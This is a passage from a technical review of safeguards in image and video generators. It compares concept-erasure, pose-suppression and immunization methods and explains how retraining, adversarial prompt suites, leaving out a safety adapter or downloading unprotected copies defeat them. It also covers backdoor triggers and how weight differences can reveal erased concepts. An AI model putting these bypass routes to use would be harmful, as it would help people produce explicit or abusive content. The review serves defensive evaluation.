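| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |

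RECE, which builds on the formula-based edit UCE, did best overall. AdvUnlearn and FMN lost safety under every kind of training. But every method's output improved on a combined measure of image quality and agreement with the prompt, so a user would see better pictures and have no reason to suspect a problem.

### How much safety the models lost

Alam and colleagues describe frequent breakdowns and a "safety collapse", and their sample pictures include explicit output from models that had produced safe pictures for the same prompts. The scores fit that description less well. By the published formula, a score above 0.5 means that a method became safer after full fine-tuning, and seven of the eleven methods scored above 0.5. FMN's score of 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 points on a scale of 100.

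Harmfulness before and after fine-tuning is not reported side by side, but for two methods it can be calculated from the safety and robustness scores. The figures for other languages are approximate because they come from combined results for several languages.

| Model and method | Harmfulness before | After training on COCO | After training in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD | 6.2 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
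| Stable Diffusion 2.1, UCE | 6.9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| FLUX, ESD | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| FLUX, UCE | 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

If Alam and colleagues used the formulas as written, the changes are small. Differences of a point or two may also depend on classifier errors. When three people checked 250 pictures, they found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. A change in picture quality could alter those error rates.

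The same doubt applies to another experiment, in which Alam and colleagues reapplied three erasure methods after the harmless training. They report that this restored 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. But RECE and ESD had scored above 0.5, so by the formula they had no loss to restore.

The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the size of the effects, because the ranking changed little when Alam and colleagues varied the learning rate or the way they combined the scores. The type of training data also mattered. With captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, ESD's average robustness on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.684 to 0.291 and UCE's from 0.942 to 0.571. Drawings and medical scans did less damage, with averages of 0.652 and 0.846.

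Some methods appeared safe on ordinary harmful prompts but failed on adversarial ones. After full fine-tuning on COCO, ESD had a safety score of 0.684 on the main set of prompts but 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell, a set designed to bring suppressed content back. RECE still scored 0.727 on Ring-A-Bell.

These results suggest that the methods whose harmfulness rose had blocked the ability to make harmful pictures rather than deleted it, since the new data contained no harmful pictures. For the other methods, the results do not show which happened.

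### LoRA and full fine-tuning by later users

Six of the eleven methods kept more safety after LoRA training than after full fine-tuning, and RECE did equally well with both. The differences were largest for STEREO and Scissorhands, which scored below 0.5 with full fine-tuning and above 0.9 with LoRA. UCE, SPM, AdvUnlearn and FMN kept more safety after full fine-tuning, though FMN's two scores are nearly the same.

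Alam and colleagues attribute the pattern to the small number of directions in which an adapter can change the network. Harmless pictures mostly push the network towards better images. A correction confined to a few directions is unlikely to disturb a safeguard spread over many layers, though it can more easily disrupt one that depends on a few local changes.

Their test of adapter size supports this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE's robustness fell from 0.923 to 0.819 and then 0.671 as the adapter rank rose from 4 to 8 and then 16. ESD's fell from 0.981 to 0.867 over the same range.

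However, the LoRA runs also made fewer passes over the data (1 to 3, compared with 10 to 20 for full fine-tuning), so some of LoRA's advantage may come from less training. Running both methods for the same number of passes would separate the two effects.

Regardless of these scores, LoRA also has the advantage of keeping the safeguarded weights frozen, so a user who notices unsafe output can remove the adapter and recover the model as the developer published it. After full fine-tuning, the user would need a separate copy of the published model.

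It is uncertain how far these findings apply to video. The results for ESD and UCE were similar on the older Stable Diffusion models and on FLUX, which uses a transformer, as recent video generators do. But a video generator also learns motion, and training it on harmless clips changes layers that an image model does not have.

### Traces of an erased concept

Safety training also leaves a record of what the developer removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports that a program could identify erased concepts by comparing a model's edited weights with the original ones. The program looks for words whose internal representations best account for the differences. It requires both sets of weights and a list of candidate words, but it works without information about which erasure method the developer used and without generating pictures or videos.

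They counted a result as correct only if the program found every erased object and named no others. On CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1-1.3B, the program met this standard every time for Facchiano and colleagues' refusal vector, whether the developer had erased one object or three. The formula for that edit suggests why, since the difference between the new and old matrices consists entirely of multiples of $r$, the direction for the unwanted content. Deng and colleagues also report high accuracy for VideoEraser, which is puzzling because other researchers say it leaves the weights unchanged.

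Comparing the models' output worked much less well. When Deng and colleagues used ESD to erase five objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a program that compared pictures generated before and after the erasure identified an average of 16% of the erased objects. One reason they give is that erasure also changes concepts nobody targeted, so it is hard to tell from a changed picture which concept the developer meant to remove.

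An identifiable trace suggests that these methods make a narrow correction to the original network. A model trained from scratch without the concept would differ from the original almost everywhere, and there would be no reason to expect the differences to identify one word so clearly. The trace does not prove that the concept is still in the model, because real deletion could leave one too.

The finding weakens Hintersdorf and colleagues' privacy argument against downloadable filters. If the original weights are public, the edited ones may also reveal who asked for protection. Deng and colleagues tested objects and artists' styles rather than private individuals, and the program can only find names on its candidate list. A developer can avoid the problem by applying the safeguard before the first release and never publishing the original weights.

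### Consequences for an inverted backdoor

Wang and colleagues did not test whether PoseGuard survives further training, so the following points about its durability are inference. PoseGuard's training does not push the generator to lose its ability to draw people. Showing an unsafe pose depends largely on abilities the generator needs for harmless poses, so it probably retains the ability to show unsafe ones.

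A user who fine-tunes the protected generator on yoga videos could weaken the safeguard without ever showing the generator an unsafe pose. This training teaches the generator to draw a person when it receives a yoga skeleton. If an unsafe skeleton has a similar internal representation, the same training steps also push its output towards a person, and none of the yoga videos train the generator to keep that output black.

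An attacker's backdoor would probably last longer than a safeguard under the same conditions. A trigger such as a single Cyrillic letter rarely occurs in ordinary captions, so harmless training has little effect on the backdoor. A safeguard needs a semantic trigger, which is much more likely to overlap with a user's training data.

Developers might help PoseGuard survive fine-tuning by adding a loss term like the one that protects the backdoor in *PersGuard*. Alam and colleagues' results suggest that training small adapters would disturb the safeguard less than retraining the whole network, provided the safeguard does not depend on a few local changes.

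A developer could test this on PoseGuard fairly easily by fine-tuning the protected generator on dance or tai chi videos and counting how many of the listed poses still produce black frames after each pass over the data. Running the test with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, for the same number of passes, would also show whether the difference between them holds for video.

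## Altered poses and adversarial prompts

Users can try to get past a safeguard without changing the model's weights, by altering the prompt, the skeletons or the reference image. This is the only option for customers of a hosted service and the easiest one for people who have downloaded a model. PoseGuard, T2VUnlearning and FADE all report tests on some altered inputs, but the developers of each safeguard ran the tests themselves, and none report an attack designed against their own method.

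### Ordinary variation, known attacks and adaptive attacks

Inputs vary even when nobody is trying to bypass a model's safeguards. People have different proportions, stand at different distances from the camera and describe the same scene in different words. Researchers usually measure robustness to this ordinary variation as an average. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), for example, tests image classifiers on 75 common image corruptions.

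A harder test uses a fixed set of known adversarial prompts, written to make the model generate content that the safeguard blocks. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs to defeat a particular safeguard, knowing how it works.

An average says little about the worst case. Let $V(x)$ be the variants of an unsafe input $x$, and let $u(x')$ be 1 if the variant $x'$ produces an unsafe video and 0 if it does not. The average and worst-case failure rates are

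$$R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\in V(x)}\left[u(x')\right]\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x'\in V(x)}u(x')\right]$$

Suppose every unsafe pose has 1,000 variants and the safeguard fails on only one. With randomly chosen variants, the failure rate is 0.1%. A user who finds the weak variant of each pose succeeds every time, so the worst-case rate is 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing that problem.

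Known adversarial prompts come closer to the worst case, but mainly for the models and defences they were designed against. Carlini and colleagues warn that an existing attack may work poorly against a new defence because nobody has adapted it, so they consider resistance to such attacks necessary but not sufficient. Resistance to ordinary harmful prompts is even weaker evidence. In Alam and colleagues' tests on image generators, some erasure methods seemed safe on these prompts but failed on adversarial ones.

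Carlini and colleagues also recommend assuming that an attacker knows everything about the defence, which is realistic when the weights are public. They allow a developer to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and users cannot extract it. PoseGuard's list of unsafe poses meets neither condition. A developer can add a pose by training another adapter, but copies already downloaded will keep the old list. Users can discover entries by submitting poses and seeing which produce black frames.

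### Shifted, resized and rotated skeletons

Wang and colleagues tested PoseGuard by moving unsafe skeletons within the frame, changing their size and rotating them. They measured suppression as in their main experiments, where a low SSIM or a high LPIPS means that the defence changed the output a lot.

| Change to the unsafe skeleton | SSIM with undefended output | LPIPS from undefended output |
|---|---|---|
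| None | 0.052 | 0.616 |
| Moved | 0.046 | 0.573 |
| Resized | 0.055 | 0.621 |
| Rotated | 0.018 | 0.569 |

None of the changes weakened the suppression much. With rotation, suppression was slightly stronger than for the original skeletons as measured by SSIM, but slightly weaker as measured by LPIPS.

Rotation is probably the most informative test. The only variation Wang and colleagues added during training was random cropping, which changes a skeleton's position and, if the program then enlarges the picture, its size. PoseGuard's training therefore probably included some moved and resized skeletons. Cropping does not rotate skeletons, so PoseGuard's response to rotated ones is better evidence that it had learned more than a fixed pattern of pixels.

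Wang and colleagues call the changes mild but do not give distances, scale factors or angles with these results. They also do not state how many poses the averages cover. This matters because if the defence failed completely on one pose out of 32, giving an SSIM of 1, the average would rise by only about 0.03. They report no scores for harmless skeletons after the same changes, so the table does not show whether PoseGuard also darkens the video when someone tilts a harmless skeleton.

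Wang and colleagues write that safety training inside the model gives lasting guarantees even in adversarial settings. Their experiments do not support this, because all the changes they describe are ordinary variation. They did not try to find the altered poses on which PoseGuard fails.

### Limb angles and the boundary of an unsafe pose

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the angles of a skeleton's limbs by hand. Their sample pictures show that PoseGuard still suppressed an unsafe pose after a small adjustment, but produced normal output once the pose had changed enough to lose its unsafe meaning. They present this as evidence that PoseGuard can tolerate variation without blocking harmless poses, but they don't report how often either result occurred.

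The pictures also fit a simpler explanation. PoseGuard might respond to any skeleton geometrically close to one in its training set, whatever the pose means. The safeguard would then stay on after a small adjustment but not after a large one, as the pictures show. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would need unsafe poses that look very different from the training examples and harmless poses that look almost identical to them.

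A pose-based safeguard should respond to every pose with the same unsafe meaning as the one it was trained on, and to no others, but the generator receives only the positions of joints. Suppose a training skeleton shows an offensive salute with the arm raised 45 degrees, and the safeguard responds to any angle within 10 degrees of that. It misses the same salute at 60 degrees and blocks someone hailing a taxi at 50. Any range wide enough to catch the second salute also blocks the person hailing a taxi, and any range narrow enough to let that person through misses more salutes.

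No boundary can separate identical skeletons, even a more complicated one that a neural network learns from more joints and more training examples. A marriage proposal and a politician begging for mercy, for example, may both be represented by the same kneeling skeleton. Starting images can be ambiguous in the same way. Ma and colleagues describe an image of hands beside a knife that leads to a cooking scene with one prompt and to self-harm with another.

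The meaning of a gesture also changes from country to country. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) examines 25 gestures, including the thumbs up, the V sign and crossed fingers, and lists 181 pairs of gesture and country, covering 76 countries, in which documented sources describe the gesture as offensive. A single worldwide rule for a gesture will therefore either annoy people in countries where it is friendly or permit insults in countries where it is offensive. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise image filters for similarly treating safety as a fixed property of a picture. PoseGuard has the same limitation because its boundary is the same in every country.

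An adaptive attacker would benefit from this problem, because an altered pose doesn't have to stay close to the original. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, which an attacker can change in any way as long as it remains harmful and evades detection. Someone who wants an offensive salute cares only about the finished video, so the test should include every skeleton that viewers would recognise as that salute.

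### Unsafe poses in longer sequences

Real videos usually mix poses. For example, someone may walk into the frame, kneel for half a second and stand up again. The only evidence that PoseGuard handles such sequences is a set of sample pictures from Wang and colleagues.

A rate would be especially useful here because a clip's average can hide the failure. Suppose a 350-frame video contains 12 frames with an unsafe pose, and PoseGuard misses three of them. It has missed a quarter of the unsafe frames, but those three frames make up less than 1% of the video.

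The generator's temporal layers pass information between frames to keep the motion smooth, which could cause two kinds of error. Harmless frames might help the generator draw a person in a nearby unsafe frame that should be black, and black frames might darken the harmless ones next to them. PoseGuard's training examples are single pictures, so they don't cover either case. A developer could measure both errors by counting the unsafe frames that remain visible and the harmless frames that lose quality, preferably at different distances from the transition between harmless and unsafe frames.

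### T2VUnlearning and Ring-A-Bell

Ordinary variation in text prompts can be enough to defeat a safeguard, as happened when Ye and colleagues trained T2VUnlearning without detailed prompts. They also tested their full method on Ring-A-Bell, which they describe as short, stylised prompts for explicit artwork.

| Frames flagged for nudity on Ring-A-Bell | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
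|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.3% | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Negative prompt | 11.8% | 14.9% | 56.7% |
| SAFREE | 14.2% | 10.6% | 50.5% |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% |

T2VUnlearning did best against the Ring-A-Bell prompts on all three generators. On HunyuanVideo, where the other two methods achieved little, it cut the number of flagged frames by 70%. One frame in five still contained nudity, compared with 12.7% on the detailed prompts.

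The Ring-A-Bell set was the easier one on the CogVideoX models, for a reason unrelated to the safeguard. Ye and colleagues found that, with no safeguard in place, their own plain, detailed prompts produced nudity in 57.1% of CogVideoX-2B's frames and 61.8% of CogVideoX-5B's, well above the figures for the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. Ring-A-Bell was developed for image generators, and the CogVideoX models are designed for long prompts, so many of the short ones may not have worked well. The 2.7% on CogVideoX-5B is a good result on this set, but it is weak evidence of how the safeguard would handle adversarial prompts written for CogVideoX.

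### FADE against four attack suites

Li, Deng and colleagues tested FADE's nudity erasure more broadly, using the attack suites Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, all from research on image generators. UnlearnDiffAtk is the closest to an attack on FADE, because its creators designed it for models that had undergone concept erasure. The table gives the attack success rate on the generator they used, Wan2.1-1.3B.

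| Version | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Wan2.1 | 93.3% | 76.4% | 52.2% | 61.3% |
| Refusal vector | 62.6% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 43.6% |
| VideoEraser | 31.5% | 41.9% | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| FADE | 21.6% | 32.1% | 7.4% | 14.6% |

FADE had the lowest rate on every suite, and VideoEraser's rates were 1.3 to 1.7 times as high. But almost a third of the P4D attacks still succeeded, which is far too many for a developer who needs to prevent nudity rather than make it less common.

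On the ordinary prompts in I2P, FADE reduced the share of flagged frames by 77%. Its reductions on the adversarial prompts were almost the same for Ring-A-Bell (77%) and MMA-Diffusion (76%), larger for UnlearnDiffAtk (86%), and clearly smaller only for P4D (58%). The refusal vector followed a similar pattern, removing 36% of the flagged frames on I2P and lowering the attack success rates by 26% to 33%.

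The comparison is rough, because one measure counts frames and the other counts attacks. Still, FADE seems to have handled most of the attacks almost as well as ordinary requests for nudity. Perhaps FADE is robust, or perhaps attacks developed for image generators are much less effective on Wan2.1. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 52.2% of the time on the unmodified model, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

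### Why the two sets of results do not compare

For Ring-A-Bell, the two studies report 20.7% for T2VUnlearning on HunyuanVideo and 21.6% for FADE on Wan2.1. The figures are close only by coincidence, because Ye and colleagues measure the share of all frames that a nudity detector flags, while Li, Deng and colleagues measure the share of attacks that succeed.

These measures can differ widely. If 20 of 100 videos, each 49 frames long, contain one flagged frame, then 20 of the 4,900 frames are flagged, or 0.4%. But the attack success rate is 20% if one flagged frame is enough for an attack to count as successful. Li, Deng and colleagues do not say how many flagged frames they required for a success. The generators also differ, and the two groups may have used different selections of Ring-A-Bell prompts.

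### The untested router

Li, Deng and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on FADE's router or frame gate, but call them a natural next step. The router is probably more exposed because, unlike the frame gate, it responds to the prompt.

When the router misses a prompt, only FADE's edit to the key and value matrices remains, and that edit alone left erased concepts largely visible. In trials with five concepts, Li, Deng and colleagues report a typical gap of more than 0.04 in cosine similarity between prompts with and without the concept, which is enough to separate most ordinary prompts but leaves little room for error. A safeguard tied to text may also miss what an input image conveys. *ConceptGuard* (2025) explains that a seemingly harmless image and a subtle prompt can be harmful together.

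Li, Deng and colleagues scored the finished videos, so a successful attack could mean either that the router left the nudity adapter off or that the adapter was on and failed. Recording the adapter's strength for each of the existing successful attacks would show which happened. If the adapter was usually off, the developer could lower the router's threshold and accept more false alarms. The adapter would need more training if it was usually on.

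## Retraining and editing the model after release

Someone who has downloaded a video generator can get past its safeguard without a clever prompt by switching to different weights, leaving out part of the program or retraining the model. How hard this is depends largely on what the developer has published.

### Four kinds of release

| What is publicly available | What a user has to do to avoid the safeguard | Whom it still stops |
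|---|---|---|
| A protected model and an older, unprotected copy | Download the older copy | People who use the protected version and do not look for another |
| Original weights with a separate safety adapter, router or steering step | Leave out the extra part | People who run the release as supplied |
| Only weights with the safeguard merged into them | Retrain or edit the weights | People without the data, hardware or skill |
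| Merged weights that the developer has also immunized | Retrain for longer, or in a way the developer did not anticipate | Some people who can retrain a model but give up when the results are poor |

How well a developer builds a safeguard into a model hardly matters if users can get an unprotected copy. Wang and colleagues' claim that PoseGuard resists tampering is untested, but even if it is true, a user could have downloaded Moore Threads' unprotected generator instead. Most of the experiments on erasure and steering also used public models, such as CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan2.1. These experiments show what a developer could do to its next model before releasing it.

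Older models remain available even when a new one has safeguards built in. If the new generator makes much better videos, someone who wants unsafe content has to either accept the older models' lower quality or do the work of unlocking the new one. The safeguard achieves little if the old and new models are about equally good. The same applies to other companies' unprotected models.

A separate safeguard, such as FADE's router or REINS's steering step, is still useful to a business that wants a safe product and has no reason to remove the safeguard.

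### Merging an adapter before release

Merging a LoRA adapter into a model's weights hides their original values. Suppose one weight is 0.70 and the adapter lowers it by 0.25. If the developer releases the original weights and the adapter separately, a user can restore the 0.70 by setting the adapter's strength to 0. Someone with only the merged weight, 0.45, cannot tell whether it came from 0.70 − 0.25 or 0.50 − 0.05.

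Merging a correction into the model's weights only works if the correction is the same for every input. Rudnik and colleagues' adapters in FOMO meet that condition, but the strength of FADE's adapters changes with the prompt, the frame and the denoising step, so no single matrix can replace them. To merge FADE, a developer would first have to train a fixed set of weights to imitate it.

Once a safety adapter is merged into a model's weights, users can no longer turn it off by changing one setting. To remove the safeguard, they need training data, a suitable graphics card and some experience. Merging does not make the safeguard any more resistant to training. The merged model behaves just as the original did with the adapter switched on, and it keeps any ability that the adapter had only suppressed. Merging also means that the developer must publish new weights to correct a false alarm.

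### Protecting adapters that people share

Users also train adapters, for example on their own face or drawing style, and share them on sites such as Civitai. An adapter for an image generator is typically about 100 MB, while the full model is often more than 5 GB. Anyone can download a harmless portrait adapter, load it into a model that produces pornography and generate nude pictures of the person whose face it was trained on.

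In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the site edit each adapter before publishing it. The adapter's owner names a concept to block, and a language model supplies synonyms and opposites. LoRAShield then changes the adapter so that words for the blocked concept have the same effect in the cross-attention layers as harmless words. A penalty keeps the adapter close to its original form. The edit takes about 14 seconds and does not require the owner's training pictures.

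They tested the method on image generators. With one popular model and an adapter for a 3D-rendered style, the nudity score fell from 0.63 to 0.02. Six combinations of model and adapter scored 0.02 to 0.13 after editing, down from 0.28 to 0.74. Combining the edited adapter with five others, one at a time, never raised the score above 0.08.

Users have more reason to load an edited adapter than a separate safety adapter, because the edited one provides a face or style they want. But the underlying model can still produce nudity without the adapter, and the edit does not change copies that people downloaded earlier. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining. They argue that retraining would damage the adapter's normal function, but acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement.

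### Immunization as a contest

Harmful fine-tuning is a more severe test than the harmless training in Alam and colleagues' benchmark, because the user can choose data that shows exactly what the developer removed. Immunization prepares the weights before release to resist this. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for it: the immunized model should work as well as before, harmful fine-tuning should give poor results, and users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Without the third requirement, a developer could meet the other two by making the weights hard to train for any purpose.

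The developer does not know who will attack the model, so most methods simulate an attacker during training. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, an early method for image generators, wrote the contest as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_A(x_I,c;\theta,\phi^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_A(x_A,c;\theta,\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer can change, and $\phi$ for the parameters the attacker trains. The attacker tries to reduce the training loss $\mathcal{L}_A$ on pictures $x_A$ of the harmful concept $c$. The developer looks for weights that keep this loss as high as possible after the attack, measured on separately drawn pictures $x_I$. This is called a min-max problem because one side minimises what the other maximises.

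For example, suppose a developer is choosing between two sets of weights. The first has a harmful loss of 0.9, which an attacker's retraining lowers to 0.2. The second starts at 0.6, and retraining lowers it only to 0.5. The second scores better under the immunization objective because it is worse at generating the concept after retraining, even though the first looks safer judged by the loss at release.

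Simulating a full attack after every change to $\theta$ would take too long. Zheng and Yeh therefore let the simulated attacker take one training step per round, continuing from where it stopped in the previous round. The developer then updates the cross-attention layers by one step to raise the loss again. When Zheng and Yeh left out the attacker and only raised the loss, the model produced poor images after someone trained it on an unrelated concept.

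### What IMMA prevented and what it damaged

Zheng and Yeh used ESD to erase one object at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the model briefly on new pictures of that object, with and without immunization. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object and how often it recognised the nine others.

| Erased object | After erasure | Retrained without IMMA | Retrained with IMMA | Other objects before IMMA | Other objects after IMMA |
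|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 2.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 58.9% |
| Church | 5.6% | 73.4% | 11.8% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Garbage truck | 3.0% | 40.8% | 7.6% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Cassette player | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 72.0% | 46.4% |
| Average of ten | 1.3% | 45.5% | 2.2% | 70.6% | 49.3% |

Without immunization, most objects came back quickly, which is further evidence that erasure had mainly blocked them. IMMA almost completely prevented this, but recognition of the other objects fell by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than half for garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this damage as a limitation.

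IMMA was useful against relearning nudity, but much less effective than against relearning parachutes, where its protection was nearly total. Without IMMA, the erased model produced about 60% fewer detections of nudity after retraining than the original Stable Diffusion. With IMMA, it produced about 80% fewer, so immunization halved the remaining detections.

Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop users from teaching the model new objects from four to six photographs each. IMMA reduced the similarity between the generated pictures and the real object by an average of 37% when users trained the model with Textual Inversion, which only learns a new word, but by 12% with DreamBooth, which changes the network's weights. For a chair and a lighthouse, the immunized model's pictures were closer to the real object than the unprotected model's were.

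### GIFT and the layers inside the network

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to avoid both IMMA's side effects and its dependence on a particular kind of attack. Their method has no simulated attacker. It alternates between ordinary training on safe pictures, which changes the whole denoising network, and a step in the cross-attention layers that damages the harmful concept. The second step uses this loss:

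$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]+\beta\sum_{j}\mathrm{MSE}(z_j,n_j)$$

The first term makes the network worse at predicting noise in harmful pictures. In the second term, $z_j$ is the activation at layer $j$ for such a picture and its prompt, $n_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance, and MSE is the average squared difference between them. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

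The first term alone could spoil the output but leave a good representation of the concept inside the network, which further training would only have to reconnect. Abdalla and colleagues push the activations towards noise in the hope of destroying the representation as well.

Alternating the two steps also has a mathematical effect. Let $g_P$ and $g_I$ be the gradients of the preservation and immunization losses, and $H_I$ the matrix of second derivatives of the immunization loss. If the preservation step has size $\alpha_P$, the next immunization gradient is approximately

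$$g_I(\theta-\alpha_P\,g_P)\approx g_I(\theta)-\alpha_P H_I\,g_P$$

The last term would be missing if the developer calculated both gradients at the same point and added them. Abdalla and colleagues argue that this term coordinates the two aims, and credit it with much of the method's ability to preserve safe content. However, the term arises whenever training alternates between two losses. It is also small in any one step, because it is proportional to the product of the two losses' step sizes.

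Tests of GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 covered 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit content. In the attack to restore Van Gogh's style, a model protected only by ESD had relearned the style by step 100. GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures but still failed to apply the style to a new subject, a cat. A model protected by IMMA produced noise throughout.

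On the 26 objects, models immunized with GIFT resisted retraining somewhat less than those immunized with IMMA, but were much better at learning safe concepts. In one example, a GIFT model immunized against learning to draw a toy tortoise could still learn to draw a particular bass guitar, while the IMMA version did much worse. In sample pictures, GIFT models also resisted training with LoRA, although Abdalla and colleagues had not prepared them for any specific training method.

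They also found that 1,000 steps of harmless training after immunization made the model better at safe content and more resistant to learning explicit content. They do not explain why. The result is surprising because similar training weakened several erasure methods in Alam and colleagues' tests, so it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

GIFT's results don't show how much time a developer gains. Continuing past step 600 takes little compute on an image generator of this size, though each step would take more on a large video model. The method also needs representative examples of the harmful content, and Abdalla and colleagues immunized each model against only one concept. A video developer might need to immunize a model against dozens, like the 50 poses in PoseGuard's collection.

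### Slow slopes and plateaus

CONDNUM and related methods try to slow harmful training by changing the shape of the loss. The curvature of the loss shows how quickly its slope changes when the weights move in a given direction. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with a suitable step size satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^{*}\rVert^2$$

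where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_t$ the position after $t$ steps and $\theta^{*}$ the attacker's ideal weights. With $\kappa=10$, the squared distance after 100 steps is at most 0.003% of its initial value. With $\kappa=1000$, the limit is about 90%, so the attack may be very slow.

Retraining may also be fast, because the formula only gives an upper limit, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(a^2+0.001\,b^2)$ has a condition number of 1,000. Starting from $a=b=1$, one step of size 1 sets $a$ to 0 and barely changes $b$. Although $b$ is still far from its ideal value, the attacker has already cut the loss by 99.9%.

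Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the harmful loss should also be flat around the published weights, so that each training step achieves little. Their method, BECON, first simulates a short step of length $\rho$ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert}$$

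When an attacker takes a small training step of length $\rho$, the harmful loss falls by about $\rho\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert$. If $\rho=0.1$ and the gradient has length 2, the loss falls by about 0.2. If immunization reduces the gradient's length to 0.1, the same step lowers the loss by only about 0.01. BECON penalises this fall and gives more weight to the examples where it would be largest. The harmful loss can remain high where the gradient is small, so a small gradient does not mean that the model is already good at the harmful task.

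BECON also raises the condition number. Calculating every curvature of a large model is impractical, so BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and compares the lengths of their gradients. It then lengthens the longest gradients and shortens the shortest. This partly conflicts with the plateau, which requires short gradients everywhere, so the balance between the two aims probably matters.

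Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON only on language models. They report that it made the models resistant to harmful fine-tuning and to relearning erased knowledge, while largely preserving their general abilities. Their theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not have, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

A developer could apply the plateau penalty to a video generator's noise-prediction loss with little change. The curvature estimate would need more adaptation, because Nguyen and colleagues derived it for a model that chooses among words. Even a successful plateau only covers the area near the published weights, and the theory does not show how much a user would have to change the weights to leave it.

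### When the real attacker differs from the simulated one

An attacker can retrain the model in ways the developer did not expect. Li and colleagues studied this problem with four immunization methods: IMMA, CONDNUM, MIMA, which covers several concepts at once, and CLAMP, which is meant to withstand long retraining. They ran experiments on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and an image classifier, and also tested CLAMP on three language models. They did not test GIFT, BECON or any video generator.

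They first attacked each model in the way its developers had anticipated. They then changed the attacker's data, the training method or the form of the published weights before training. To measure the remaining protection, they used the similarity gap ratio:

$$\mathrm{SGR}=100\times\frac{U_{\text{original}}-U_{\text{immunized}}}{U_{\text{original}}}$$

$U$ measures how well each model performs the harmful task after the attack. If the original reaches a similarity of 0.50 to an artist's work and the immunized model reaches 0.40, the score is 20. A score of 0 means immunization made no difference, and a negative score means the immunized model learned the task better than the original.

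A perfect score of 100 is unrealistic for artistic style because even unrelated pictures have some similarity. In the sample pictures, models with scores of around 20 or 30 visibly failed to imitate the artist. The averages below cover five artists for IMMA and CLAMP, and four groups of two or three artists for MIMA. The last column gives the range of average scores across kinds of change.

| Method | Attacker as anticipated | Attacker who differed |
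|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 3.5 to 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 9.2 to 15.5 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | −5.3 to 8.2 |

IMMA lost more than half its protection under each kind of change, and in one of the MIMA tests the immunized models learned every artist's style better than the original model did. On the image classifier, the score fell below zero for two of four tasks with CONDNUM and for one of four with CLAMP.

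The methods did not always fail. CLAMP kept 86% of its protection for one artist, Kelly McKernan, when Li and colleagues changed several aspects of the data together. IMMA's score for the same artist fell from 23.6 to −1.5. A developer could therefore get a good result for one concept and wrongly assume the method is reliable for others.

Preparing for a wider range of attacks did not help much. Li and colleagues repeated the IMMA immunization with more varied training examples, meant to cover one of the changes that had weakened it. The average score was 18.8 against the expected attacker but still only 8.8 against a different one.

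These results explain why a developer's own tests can be misleading when the test attacker closely resembles the one simulated in training, since the model has in effect been trained for the test. Carlini and colleagues' advice to design attacks against the particular defence applies to retraining and editing as much as it does to prompts.

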